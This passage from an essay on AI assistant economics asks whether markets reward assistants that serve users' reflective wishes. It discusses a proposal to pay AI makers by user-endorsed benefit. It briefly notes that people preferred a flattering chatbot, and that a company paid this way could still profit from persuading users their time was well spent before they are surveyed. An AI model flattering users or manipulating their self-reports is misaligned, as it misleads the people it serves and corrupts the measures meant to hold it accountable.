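Competition would reward restraint only if customers could recognise it, and they may not be good at that. Ellis and Huang let people decide whether an AI that had seen their choices or one that had read their instructions should choose lotteries for them. Excluding ties, 56 per cent picked the one that predicted them better, which is not clearly different from chance. Maya would find it even harder to tell which of two assistants was serving her reflective wishes, since the difference might take months to appear. In Cheng's experiment, people also preferred the chatbot that flattered them.

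On the other hand, people will pay something for help restraining themselves. Participants in the phone experiment valued the limit-setting feature at about $6 a month. Maya may also choose her subscriptions at breakfast, when an assistant that helps her practise sounds more attractive than one that never says no. So there is probably a market for restraint, but at ten o'clock Maya will always be able to switch to a rival that makes the video at once.

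Edelman and colleagues suggest changing what companies get paid for. They argue that platforms now reduce a person's wish for meaningful connection to a count of daily users, which the market then reduces to quarterly revenue, and most of what the person cared about is lost. They propose intermediaries that would bargain for large groups of users and pay the makers of AI assistants according to how much the users benefited, judged by the users' own values. An intermediary acting for 10,000 people might pay $10 a month for each of them, and another $20 for each who still endorsed, six months later, how the assistant had affected their life.

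A company paid like this would gain nothing from Maya watching a tenth video in one night, but it would still profit from persuading her, before the survey, that she had spent her evenings well. Edelman and colleagues list measures that resist this kind of manipulation among the unsolved problems. At the very least, the intermediary would have to survey Maya itself and compare her answers with what she said she wanted before the assistant had influenced her.
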